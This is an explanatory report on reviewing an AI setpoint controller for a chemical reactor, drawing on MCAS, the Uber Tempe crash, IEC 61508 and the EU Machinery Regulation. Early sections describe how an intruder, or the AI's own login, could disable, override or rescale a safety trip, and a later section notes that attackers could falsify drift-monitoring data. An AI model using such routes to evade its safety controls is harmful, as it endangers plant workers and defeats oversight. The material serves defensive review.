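In 2017, attackers put malicious software on the safety controllers that were supposed to shut down a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in an emergency. The attack involved no AI, and the plant shut down without a disaster, but the attackers had reached the equipment the plant relied on if its ordinary controls failed.

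A route that would let an intruder disable the trip is a blocking fault even if nobody has ever used it. The reactor's calculation is based on the trip failing at random, on a few demands in 10,000. An intruder could disable the trip and then cause a demand, and successful tests don't make that less likely.

HSE's *Cyber security* lists the internet, corporate networks, maintenance activities, software upgrades and unauthorised access as possible sources of attack on industrial control systems. If the AI's computer can reach the trip, the supplier's update route is another possible source, because anyone who breaks into the supplier may be able to reach the trip through it.

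The reviewer should check more than the trip's program, because someone could also defeat the trip by overriding it, raising its threshold or changing its sensor's scaling. With the wrong scaling, the sensor might show 90 °C when the vessel is at 110 °C. The reviewer should log in as the AI, as the supplier and as an ordinary operator, and try to make each of these changes.

The safest design has no network path for writing to the trip. If engineers need one for maintenance, a physical switch on the trip's cabinet can block changes until someone turns it, and an alarm should sound until the switch is turned back. A password alone is weaker, since an attacker who has taken over an engineer's computer may also have the password.

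### Authority that grew after the hazard analysis

The original version of MCAS could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees and worked only at higher speeds. In March 2016, after test pilots found poor handling near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The FAA approved the aircraft a year later. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, describes a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

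The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that the review team found Boeing had not updated the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed expansion. Boeing says it told regulators about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. According to AINonline (2020), the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they didn't. These accounts can all be true, so a reviewer should rely on the current hazard analysis rather than anyone's memory of a briefing.

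Boeing gave unintended MCAS movement a hazard rating of "Major" in normal flight. According to the Indonesian accident report, quoted by AirInsight, that rating did not require a more rigorous analysis.

MCAS had more authority than the 2.5-degree limit suggests, because the limit applied to each command, whatever the position of the tail surface, and MCAS could issue another command five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch. On the first flight that crashed, it activated more than 20 times. Boeing's redesign allows one activation for each event and stops the movement while the pilots still have enough control to recover. The reactor design similarly needs the 85 °C maximum as well as the limit of 0.5 °C a minute on setpoint changes, because the rate limit alone would let the AI reach any temperature eventually.

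Suppose the reactor's supplier finds during testing that 90 °C gives more product, and widens the AI's setpoint range from 75–85 °C to 75–90 °C. The AI can now hold the vessel only ten degrees below the trip temperature, and the worst-case rise to runaway takes 5 minutes instead of 5 minutes and 50 seconds. Every row of the hazard study that mentions the setpoint needs rechecking. The reviewer can find the mismatch by comparing the range in the installed code with the range in the study. Until the two agree, the reviewer should refuse approval, even if the new range later turns out to be safe.

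A design can have this fault and still comply with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that an unfinished FAA review after the first crash found no "noncompliances", despite gaps in what Boeing had supplied. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that a system that complies with every applicable rule is not necessarily safe, because the people who write the rules can't foresee every interaction in a complex system.

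Specification was the largest cause in the study of 34 control-system incidents from the first section, and later changes were also a prominent cause. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the full breakdown. The incident counts below are calculated from the percentages.

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44 percent | 15 |
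| Changes after commissioning | 20 percent | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15 percent | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15 percent | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6 percent | 2 |

Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share attributed to specification could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 60 percent, and the share attributed to later changes from about 10 to 37 percent. There's little reason to think the sample was random, since HSE's *Out of control* (2003), which contains the study, uses the incidents to raise awareness of obvious, preventable defects. The study also covers only accidents, so it can't show how many plants had the same defects and came to no harm.

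HSE left the analysis unchanged from the 1995 edition, though it considers the lessons still valid. IPESearch's *Avoiding errors when designing safety systems* (2024) calls the booklet one of the most cited publications on functional safety, but being widely cited doesn't add incidents to the analysis. The categories may also fit AI poorly. If a model fails because its training data included no examples with warm cooling water, one analyst might blame the specification and another the design. The study supports examining specifications and changes closely, but it doesn't justify predicting that 44 percent of accidents with AI will start in the specification.

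### A person without time or information

Suppose the hazard study names the operator as the protection against a loss of cooling, with an alarm at 90 °C. The operator has to start closing the feed valve before the reading passes 105 °C. If the reading rises by 6 °C a minute, the operator has two and a half minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and act. If the slowest crew in a drill takes four minutes, the operator isn't a protection, even if the average crew takes only 90 seconds. The operator also needs the right information, and a stuck sensor would raise no alarm.

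In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's internal documents recorded this, along with a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing never gave the test result to the FAA. Airline pilots had less information than the test pilot because Boeing had obtained permission to leave MCAS out of their manuals. A message showing that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional indicator.

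The FAA later required that if the tail-surface system failed in any foreseeable way, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. It applied this rule even to an extremely remote computer failure found during the review, and Boeing added a monitor to shut down erroneous commands automatically. Pilots still received new procedures and training. Under the same rule, the reactor's owner could keep the alarm and train the operators, but the trip would have to work without them.

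The Uber car in Tempe contained learned components. The NTSB notes that developing such driving systems relies on machine learning. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, well before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other", then changes to "bicycle". Each change discards the record of her earlier movement |
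| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the operator |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour |

A careful design review might have missed the classification errors, since nobody can foresee every mistake by a learned model. But people had chosen the braking rules, and reviewers could have read them. Uber suppressed braking because it worried about false alarms. The software also would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. In both situations, the design relied on the operator.

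Uber had also removed other protections. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. In a British reconstruction of the crash, a standard Volvo with these functions on either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. The operator in the car that crashed was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Supervisors could have spotted this habit in recordings from the car's cameras, but they rarely checked them.

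The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, which suggests the safeguard could have worked. But the investigators also cite consistent research showing that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber relied on one person to pay constant attention during a task that makes attention drift. The alert couldn't make up for this because it sounded when the car was less than four meters from the pedestrian.

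After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radar so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also phased out the suppression and reported no increase in hard braking from false detections. So the company could have kept both protections, with drawbacks that seem small compared with the safety it gave up. When a supplier says that a protection has to be off for the AI to work, the reviewer should ask what alternatives the supplier has tried.

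### Missing or editable records

A log that misses stops, or that lets a supervisor with a production target delete them, should block approval. The reactor's approval assumes no more than one demand a year on the stop function, but with such a log the true figure could be ten without anyone noticing. Good results can't compensate for this fault, because the evidence for them comes from the same records.

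In Tempe, the car's data let investigators follow the classifications to a tenth of a second. Uber could then simulate the same scene with its revised software, and the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. The record before the first 737 MAX crash was much poorer. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* lists contributing factors from the Indonesian report. One was that the aircraft's flight and maintenance log omitted a continuous stall warning and the crew's use of an emergency checklist. With those entries, maintenance staff would have had a better chance of recognising how serious the fault was.

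The reviewer can test the reactor's log by causing a stop, then trying to edit the entry from every account, including the AI's. The reviewer can also cut the network for an hour to see whether readings go missing. If the log works but keeps only 30 days of data, the reviewer can approve the design on the condition that staff copy the log each week.

Missing design records can also block approval. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites, gives examples of the documents a company might supply, including hazard studies, the safety requirements specification, and reports from testing and commissioning. If nobody can find the calculation behind the reactor's 100 °C trip, the number may still be right, but the reviewer can't tell whether it allows for the 45 seconds the feed valve takes to close. The owner then has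 to redo the calculation before approval.

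## Running the review and repeating it after changes

A reviewer who first sees the reactor's design a week before start-up will find the valves already installed and the owner with a production date to meet. IEC 61511 therefore spreads functional safety assessment over the plant's life. The 61508 Association lists five stages, shown here with questions to ask about the reactor.

| Stage | When it takes place | What the reviewer settles on the reactor |
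|---|---|---|
| 1 | After the hazard study and the safety requirements specification, which states what each safety function must do | Whether the stop function has the right requirements, such as a 60-second response |
| 2 | After the design | Whether the drawings and logic meet those requirements |
| 3 | After installation and final testing, before feed enters the vessel | Whether the installed plant matches the design and the crews can run it |
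| 4 | After some experience of operation | Whether real demands and failures match the assumptions |
| 5 | After a modification, and before dismantling | Whether the changed plant is still safe |

Mary Ann Lundteigen's university course text, also titled *Functional safety and IEC 61508*, describes stages 3 and 4 as mandatory and stages 1 and 2 as recommended. It gives five years as an example interval between stage 4 assessments. The Association finds that owners often plan only stage 3. This saves no work, because the assessors still have to examine everything, and their findings come too late to prevent rework. Correcting a feed valve that is too slow requires changing a line on a datasheet at stage 2, but replacing the valve and delaying start-up at stage 3.

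US workplace safety rules offer a shorter model for the last check before start-up. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a pre-startup safety review must confirm four things before hazardous chemicals enter a new process:

- The construction and equipment match the design specifications.
- Adequate procedures for safety, operation, maintenance and emergencies are in place.
- The employer has done a hazard analysis and resolved its recommendations.
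- Every employee who will operate the process has completed training.

This review would catch a missing valve or an untrained crew, but it might miss a trip temperature that is wrong in the specification, which is why stage 1 matters.

### Choosing the reviewers

Under IEC 61508, the assessor's independence depends on the highest SIL among the plant's safety functions. Yokogawa summarises the rule in the 2010 edition.

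| Highest SIL | Least independent assessor allowed | Preferred in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A separate person | – |
| 2 | A separate person | A separate department |
| 3 | A separate department | A separate organisation |
| 4 | A separate organisation | – |

The AI raised the demands on the reactor's stop function, which moved the function's requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. A colleague from outside the project might have been enough to assess the old design, but the new one needs at least a separate department. IEC (1997), an early text of the standard, lists reasons to choose a more independent assessor, including a complex design, new technology and little experience with anything similar. A learned model that moves the setpoint fits that description, so a separate organisation should assess the reactor. This can be an in-house group if its management and resources are separate from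 the project's.

Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) warns that many companies discover gaps in independence late, when assessors already work inside the project team. Intertek has an interest in saying so because it sells independent assessments, but the reactor example shows how easily this could happen. People installing an AI to save cooling water may not think about who is allowed to assess the trip. Nunns writes in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain* that IEC 61511 is more relaxed than IEC 61508 and doesn't link independence to the SIL. The owner should therefore name the standard in the assessment plan before choosing an assessor.

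Independent reviewers also need to know enough to notice what is missing. The 61508 Association finds that the most serious gaps tend to be in areas a project hasn't addressed at all. An assessor who knows valves but not machine learning might never ask which seasons the training data cover. For the reactor, a sensible team would be an outside lead assessor, a process engineer from another plant, an operator from this plant and a data scientist who doesn't work for the supplier.

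The reviewers need access to everyone involved and to all relevant information, as IEC requires. A supplier may object that its training data are a trade secret. Where US rules apply, employers must give hazard analysts and compliance auditors the information they need even if it is a trade secret, though employers may ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Where those rules don't apply, an owner can write the same terms into the purchase contract.

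Reviewers should be careful about giving advice, because it can compromise their independence. A reviewer who rewrites the reactor's setpoint clamp, for example, would later have to judge their own code. Nunns proposes a code of conduct under which assessors give advice only when their independence isn't at risk.

### Documents and the order of questions

The reviewer and the project team first agree on a plan that covers the scope of the review, the people involved and the evidence. The documents then follow the order of the questions.

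| Question | Documents |
|---|---|
| What may the AI read, write and switch off? | Authority inventory, network drawing, login permissions |
| What could go wrong, and how often? | Hazard study, layer calculation |
| Which limits and response times follow from that? | Safety envelope with its derivations, safety requirements specification |
| What enforces them when the AI is wrong? | Code for the clamp and filter, trip logic, time budget, list of shared parts |
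| How does production resume after a stop? | Recovery procedure |
| Did the system meet its acceptance criteria? | Criteria dated before the tests, results, software versions, serial numbers |
| Can people run and maintain it? | Operating procedures, drill results, training records, change procedure |

The order matters because each answer depends on the ones before it. If the AI's login permissions also let it change the feed rate, but the hazard study covers only the setpoint, the reviewer can return the package at once without checking the test results, since the tests would have left out the feed rate too.

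Reviewers can start by checking for common gaps. The 61508 Association reports that safety requirements specifications often lack the actual demand rate, the required speed of response or the criteria for successful action. For the reactor, a specification with all three gaps might read "the trip closes the feed valve at 100 °C", leaving out how often the trip will be needed, how fast it must act and how tightly the valve must shut. The Association also wants test records to give the version and serial number of each item the testers used. For a learned model, the equivalent is a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. Changing even one of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, almost certainly changes the hash.

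In the process Lundteigen describes, assessors spot-check the main documents rather than read everything. One or two people prepare for a few days, and the visits and interviews take another one or two days. The reactor review will probably take longer because its reviewers also have to examine training data, simulator results and the AI's code. After the checks, the assessors discuss unclear points with the team, write a report and go through it at a final meeting.

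### What each decision means

Nunns describes the results as acceptance, qualified acceptance and rejection, which correspond to approval, conditional approval and refusal. Acceptance means there is enough evidence that the system meets the relevant requirements. Qualified acceptance means some evidence is lacking and the team must take remedial action. Rejection means gaps in the evidence leave the assessors with serious concerns about safety, so urgent work and a new assessment follow.

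| Decision | Example on the reactor | What may run |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The design has met every criterion | The AI, from 75 to 85 °C |
| Conditional approval | Tests with cooling water above 25 °C are missing | The AI, but fixed logic removes it from control when the water is warmer than 25 °C |
| Refusal | The AI's login can change the trip setting, which is a blocking fault | The ordinary controller, once someone has disconnected the AI from the network |

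Qualified acceptances often have mundane causes. Nunns mentions clients who never formally approved key documents, and poor safety requirements specifications. The owner can collect a missing signature after start-up if the document is sound, but a missing test, such as one in hot weather, needs a restriction like the one in the table. Each condition also needs an end date. If the owner hasn't supplied the evidence by then, the AI should be removed from control until someone does, because automatically renewing the condition would amount to approving the system without the evidence.

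The assessors only make recommendations, and the plant's owner keeps the final responsibility even after hiring others to do the work. For the reactor, the lead reviewer should sign the findings and the plant manager should sign the decision to operate. If the manager decides against the recommendation, the record should include the reasons. The reviewer should also confirm that each action is complete, so a supervisor with a production target can't close a finding alone.

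### One entry, completed well and badly

Both entries below concern the same test of the reactor's stop function, in which the feed valve closed 20 times out of 20.

| Field | Useful entry | Useless entry |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The feed valve closes fully within 60 seconds of the vessel passing 100 °C, every time | Stop function tested? |
| Evidence | Test record of 6 October 2026: 20 closures against normal feed pressure, valve 40318, trip logic version 2.3 | |
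| Finding | Not met. In run 14 the response took 67 seconds, which gives a peak of about 116 °C instead of 115 °C | Yes |
| Action | Clean the valve, then repeat all 20 closures. The AI stays disconnected until they pass | |
| Owner | R. Patel, maintenance engineer | |
| Closing date | Due 20 October. Closed 16 October after 20 closures, the slowest taking 58 seconds. Checked by the lead reviewer | |

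The "yes" is true, since someone did test the stop function, but it leaves out the slow closure because the question didn't include a time limit. Nobody can repeat the test from this entry or tell which valve was in the pipe. The useful entry also records a failure that didn't endanger the vessel, since 116 °C is below the runaway temperature. Recording this failure matters because the valve may be starting to clog, and a later reviewer can compare the 67 seconds with new measurements.

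An entry marked "not applicable" needs a reason as well. "No language model in this system" is a reason that an auditor can check.

### How an auditor uses the sheet

A year later, an auditor can use the completed sheet to see where to check whether people followed the procedures. The US rules require an audit at least every three years, by at least one person who knows the process. The employer must document a response to each finding and keep the last two reports. For the reactor, an audit in the first year would be wise, because a supplier could replace the model several times in three years.

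The auditor usually can't trace every entry. Suppose the sheet has 120 entries, and 12 of them have no real evidence behind them. A random sample of 20 has about a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one entry is bad, the chance of finding it falls to 20 in 120, or 17 percent. The auditor should therefore always check the entries on which the stop function and the AI's permissions depend, and sample the rest at random.

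To trace the valve entry, the auditor opens the test record, finds the 20 closures in the plant's own log and reads the serial number on the valve. The auditor also traces in the other direction, by picking a login, a cable or a sensor in the plant and asking for the entry that covers it. This can reveal omissions, such as a remote login that the supplier has added since the review, which would not appear in any sample of the old entries.

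Comparing the installed system with the approved one might produce this list.

| Item | Approved | Found a year later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | Hash recorded at approval | Same hash | No finding |
| Setpoint range in the code | 75 to 85 °C | 75 to 85 °C | No finding |
| Feed valve | Number 40318 | Number 40772, same type | Nobody timed the new valve after fitting it |
| Overrides of the trip | One hour at most, with a signature | One lasted nine days | The procedure failed |
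| Demands on the stop function | One a year assumed | Three | Check the assumption |

Three demands in a year don't prove that the assumption is wrong, because even if the true rate were one a year, three or more would occur in about 8 percent of years. But the auditor should pass the figure to the assessors, whose job is to judge whether the reactor is still safe enough.

### Which changes reopen the review

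The US rules require a written procedure for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before a change, the procedure must address how long the change will last and which operating instructions it affects. The employer must train the affected staff before the process restarts.

The procedure exempts a "replacement in kind", which is a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A new pump of the same model normally qualifies. For an AI, only an identical copy of the approved file should qualify. A supplier might argue that a retrained AI does too, because it reads the same sensors and requests setpoints in the same range, but two models that fit that description can request different setpoints on the same hot afternoon.

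The 61508 Association recommends controlling any change that affects how often hazards or demands arise, how serious the consequences are, or how the process responds. Its examples include adjusting a controller's setpoint, which the reactor's AI does throughout the day. The owner can't review each adjustment, so the original approval has to cover every setpoint path within the AI's range and rate limit, and anything outside those limits is a new change.

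| Change | What to repeat | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | All tests of the AI's behaviour, the estimate of the demand rate, and the trials without authority and with limited authority | Trip temperature, trip logic, valve tests |
| Training data | The same, once the supplier has retrained the model, plus a check of which conditions the new data cover | The same |
| Prompts, or the plant summary that a language model receives | The same as for new weights | The same |
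| Sensor of the same type | Calibration, and a test of the trip if the trip uses the sensor | Everything else |
| Sensor of a different type or in a new place | Response time, error allowance, search for shared parts, and the AI's tests if it reads the sensor | Recovery procedure |
| A safety limit or the AI's range | Hazard study, derivation of the limit, layer calculation, tests at the new value | Valve closing time |
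| Cooling, feed, stirrer or recipe | Hazard study, worst-case temperature rise, time budget, simulator's accuracy, then the AI's tests | Login permissions |
| Network or login permissions | Authority inventory, attempts to alter the trip | The AI's behaviour tests |

The list includes prompts because a small edit to one can change behaviour as much as new weights can. In Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, adding one figure to the plant summary almost eliminated the product's deviation from its target.

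New weights don't require repeating the whole review. The trip's logic and temperature don't depend on the AI, so the 598 tests of that logic remain valid. But the AI's operating record doesn't carry over to the new version, which needs three months of running without authority, while the approved version stays in control, and then three months with limited authority. This makes weekly retraining impractical, but owners can collect improvements into one or two releases a year and keep the last approved file so that they can restore it.

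A change to the plant can reopen the review even if the AI stays the same. Suppose a new recipe makes the reaction hotter, and a loss of cooling now raises the temperature by 8 °C a minute instead of 6. From 85 °C, the vessel reaches 120 °C in about 4 minutes and 20 seconds, a minute and a half sooner than before. If the overshoot stays at 8 °C, the peak after a trip rises from 115 to 117 °C. The trip still keeps the vessel below 120 °C, but only by 3 °C, and the overshoot probably needs to be measured again. The AI also learned from the reactor's behavior under the old recipe, so its tests have to be repeated on an updated simulator.

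The requirement for a pre-startup safety review is too narrow to determine when the design review should be repeated. US employers must do a pre-startup review of a modified plant only when the modification changes the written process safety information, such as the safe limits or the equipment list. Retraining a model might not change any of that information.

### Drift in operation

The system can also move away from the tested conditions even if no one changes it. In data drift, the inputs change, while in concept drift, the relationship between inputs and results changes. Cooling water at 30 °C is data drift if the AI was trained on water up to 27 °C. Deposits on the cooling jacket cause concept drift, because opening the valve to 60 percent now removes less heat. Myklebust and colleagues suggest monitoring both inputs and outputs, then returning to whichever design phase the problem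 affects. If the jacket is dirty, it may be better to clean it than to retrain the AI.

Counting demands is a slow way to detect drift. Suppose the owner reopens the layer calculation after four demands within a calendar year. At the assumed rate of one demand a year, this would happen by chance in about 2 percent of years, but even if the true rate had tripled, it would happen in only about 35 percent. The owner therefore also needs to watch for more frequent events, such as the cooling valve passing 90 percent open or the vessel passing 90 °C.

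Eide and Holt, whose proposal for robots includes the graded stop described earlier, treat compliance as the system's distance from an approved baseline. The baseline is a region that includes the tested behaviour and surroundings. The distance is zero inside the region and is measured from the nearest edge outside it. If the reactor's tests covered cooling water from 8 to 27 °C, the distance is zero at 25 °C and 3 °C at 30 °C. In practice no single number can describe the whole system, so the owner has to choose several measurements and a threshold for each.

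| Kind of drift | A possible measurement on the reactor | Response that Eide and Holt propose |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI's answers to 100 fixed test inputs | Restrict, re-evaluate, suspend or withdraw the AI's authority |
| Cognitive, meaning the abilities shown in certification tests | Share of disturbances in which the AI moves the setpoint needlessly | The same |
| Operational | Time above 90 °C | The same |
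| Environmental | Cooling-water temperature outside the tested range | Certify the system for the new conditions, or revise the approved conditions |

Under the proposal, confirmed drift automatically narrows the AI's authority, but only a human review can widen it. Eide and Holt point out that better results than expected can be misleading. For example, the reactor's AI might have had a quiet winter because the water was cold. A single bad reading doesn't count until a second reading or a check of its origin confirms it, since otherwise every sensor fault would permanently reduce the system's authority. That delay is reasonable for approval decisions, but the trip can't wait until the next day for a second reading.

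The proposed response to environmental drift seems too weak for the reactor. It revises the baseline but not the AI's authority, on the grounds that the AI hasn't got worse. But nobody has tested the AI with water at 30 °C, and certification could take months. Until then, fixed logic should hand control to the ordinary controller. Automatic narrowing also needs testing on the plant, because a sudden cut from 85 to 82 °C requires extra cooling when there may be none to spare.

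Eide and Holt have not tested the scheme, even in simulation, and give no thresholds. They also note that attackers could falsify the monitoring data to hide drift or force a stop. The reactor's owner could still write down the tested conditions and set a threshold for each measurement and a deadline for responding, because these parts of the scheme need no new theory.

### The evidence on checklists

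The best-known evidence that checklists prevent harm comes from surgery. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) describes a trial of a 19-item list in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Researchers recorded complications and deaths before and after each hospital introduced the list. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) makes a similar comparison at 101 hospitals after the province encouraged all of them to adopt checklists.

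| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Patients with complications, before and after | 11.0 and 7.0 percent | 3.86 and 3.82 percent, adjusted for differences between patients |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent | No significant change |

Chance is unlikely to explain the Ontario result. If complications there had fallen by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, about 1,500 fewer patients would have had them after the change, but the measured difference corresponds to about 40. However, researchers in the eight hospitals followed patients directly, while Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which may miss some complications. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without the checklist over the same period, so other changes could have affected both results.

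How hospitals used the checklist may matter more than the checklist itself. In The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, Harvard patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape questions how fully the Ontario hospitals had adopted it. In HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, Urbach suggests that a mandate may fail where hospitals aren't committed to the idea. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. The evidence also applies only partly to design reviews, because a surgical checklist prompts a team minutes before it acts, while a design review collects evidence over months. The studies give no reason to expect that a completed checklist will make a reactor safer.

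### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Myklebust and colleagues recommend one for AI because the functional safety standards lag behind the technology, and they compare making one to arguing in a court of law. Part of the safety case for the reactor might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
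| Claim | The vessel bursts no more than 5 times in a million years |
| Argument | The stop function faces at most one demand a year and fails on at most 5 in 10,000. The relief device fails on 1 in 100. These failures are independent |
| Evidence | The 30 simulated years, the failure calculation, the list of shared parts |
| Challenge | Could one power failure stop the cooling and disable part of the protection? |

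A written argument shows how the pieces of evidence depend on each other, which a checklist of the same evidence may not. For example, an engineer who learns that demands have risen to three a year can see from the argument that the expected frequency has tripled to 15 in a million years. Challenging the claim is just as important, because it makes the team look for reasons it could be false.

But a safety case can become a formality too. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. When the manufacturer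 handed over its work, more than 40 percent of the hazards were still open and more than 30 percent were unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that the exercise had become paperwork. A reviewer who sampled the entries and asked for the evidence behind them would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, combines the two approaches. It requires the developer to write a safety case and provides long lists of topics that the case must cover or give a reason for leaving out. The lists help because a convincing argument can still overlook a hazard. The standard sets no pass mark for performance, so its value depends on the people who judge the argument, and it requires an independent assessment. It also calls for developers to measure in operation whether the claims remain true. UL 4600 was written mainly for driverless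 vehicles, and a full case would be excessive for an AI that moves one setpoint by ten degrees.

The reactor's owner can borrow the idea by adding a checklist column that names the claim each entry supports. The entry on the feed valve's closing time would support the claim that the vessel peaks at no more than 115 °C. When engineers later propose a different valve, they can follow that link to the time budget and the trip temperature, and recheck both before anyone installs the new valve.

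## What laws, regulators and certifiers ask for

The reactor can pass a safety review and still be illegal for its owner to use, because the law may require particular evidence or a particular assessor. On 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive as the European Union's main law on machines. The EU wanted a new law partly because a 2020 report by the European Commission, its executive body, had found gaps in how product-safety law dealt with AI and robotics.

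### Which systems the Machinery Regulation covers

Machinery is, broadly, a set of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application and driven by a motor or other drive. The reactor's motor-driven stirrer fits this definition. Machines that work together under common control can also count as one machine, so the stirrer, feed pump and control system may be a single machine. The owner should get legal advice on where the machine ends, since a different EU law covers the vessel as pressure equipment.

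Most duties fall on the manufacturer. An owner who builds a reactor for its own use is also its manufacturer.

The Regulation applies mainly to new machines, but adding AI to an old one can count as a "substantial modification". Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A change is substantial only if the original manufacturer didn't plan it and it creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also call for either a new protective device that requires altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength.

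The reactor's AI raised the stop function's requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The project probably counts as a substantial modification if the owner responds by adding sensors and changing the trip's logic, but probably not if the owner narrows the AI's range until the old stop function is good enough. Retraining the model usually won't count either, even though the owner has to repeat the AI's tests. The owner therefore can't use the legal definition to decide when to reopen the design review.

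### The control-system rules as checklist questions

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets out the essential health and safety requirements. Sections 1.2.1 to 1.2.4 cover control systems, control devices, starting and stopping, and a reviewer can turn their requirements into questions.

| Requirement | Checklist question | Evidence on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a hazardous way, including while the machine learns | Can the AI, its training program or an operator move a safety limit to a dangerous value? | Attempts from every login to change the 100 °C trip and the 85 °C maximum |
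| A self-evolving system may not act beyond its defined task and movement space | Where is the task written down, and what blocks a command outside it? | Authority inventory, and a test request for 200 °C |
| A self-evolving system with software-based safety functions must keep data on its safety decisions for one year | Can an engineer retrieve the data behind a stop that happened 11 months ago? | Retrieval of an old test stop |
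| The control system must keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload | Who changed the safety software, when, and to which version? | Version log, compared with the installed files |
| People must be able to correct a self-evolving system at all times | Can an operator correct it in every mode, even if the AI or its network has failed? | Drill with the network cut |
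| Hazardous controls must need a deliberate action, and controls must normally be outside danger zones | Could someone open the feed by accident, or have to approach a hot vessel to stop it? | Inspection of each control |
| Starting and restarting must need a deliberate action, with exceptions | What can start without a person, and why is that safe? | List of automatic starts, each with its hazard analysis |
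| A stop must take priority over a start, and the emergency stop must work in every mode | Does the stop work while the AI is sending commands, and does the feed stay shut after someone releases the button? | Stop test in each mode |

The rule on settings is narrower than Samizo-AITL's ban on learned limits because it covers only changes that could lead to a hazard. A learned limit that can only tighten a fixed outer limit could comply, if tightening is also safe. But the rule is broader in that it also covers changes made by operators. If a supervisor raised the trip from 100 to 110 °C to avoid needless stops, the vessel would peak at 125 °C, past the point of runaway, given the sensor error, response time and overshoot from earlier sections. The control system must prevent that change, whoever requests it.

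For a robot, "movement space" is a physical area. The reactor's AI moves nothing itself, so the useful part of the rule is the defined task. The AI's task could be to request setpoints within the safety envelope. The clamp and rate limiter would then be the evidence that the AI can't go beyond that task.

The record-keeping periods are short for a design review. If the stop function faces one demand a year, a one-year record covers about one stop, and an auditor who comes every three years would find most of the data gone. The five-year period starts when someone uploads the software, so the owner could delete the log entry for a 2027 version in 2032 while that version is still running. The owner should keep both records for longer. The law requires them only so that a national authority can check compliance on request, so this requirement gives an injured worker no right to see them.

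The restart rule applies after a stoppage from any cause and to significant changes in operating conditions. It has two exceptions, both allowed only if they create no hazard: a person may restart the machine from a control meant for something else, and a machine in automatic mode may restart without anyone's intervention. Samizo-AITL's ban on immediate automatic recovery is therefore stricter than the law. A feed valve that reopened as soon as the vessel cooled would still break the rule, but readmitting the AI automatically after a brief network failure could comply under the conditions in the section on recovery. Under Section 1.2.6, neither losing nor regaining a network connection may create a hazard, so testers should check what happens both when they disconnect the cable and when they reconnect it.

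An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks. This supports having the button shut off the reactor's feed but leave the stirrer and cooling on. The emergency stop must also be a backup to other protection, so a design that relies on the button alone fails this requirement.

The ergonomics section of Annex III also requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands long concentration. Uber's test car in Tempe depended on that kind of monitoring. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also give operators an understandable explanation of what it is going to do and why. At Yokkaichi, where the AI moved valves in unfamiliar ways, such explanations might have prevented some of the phone calls.

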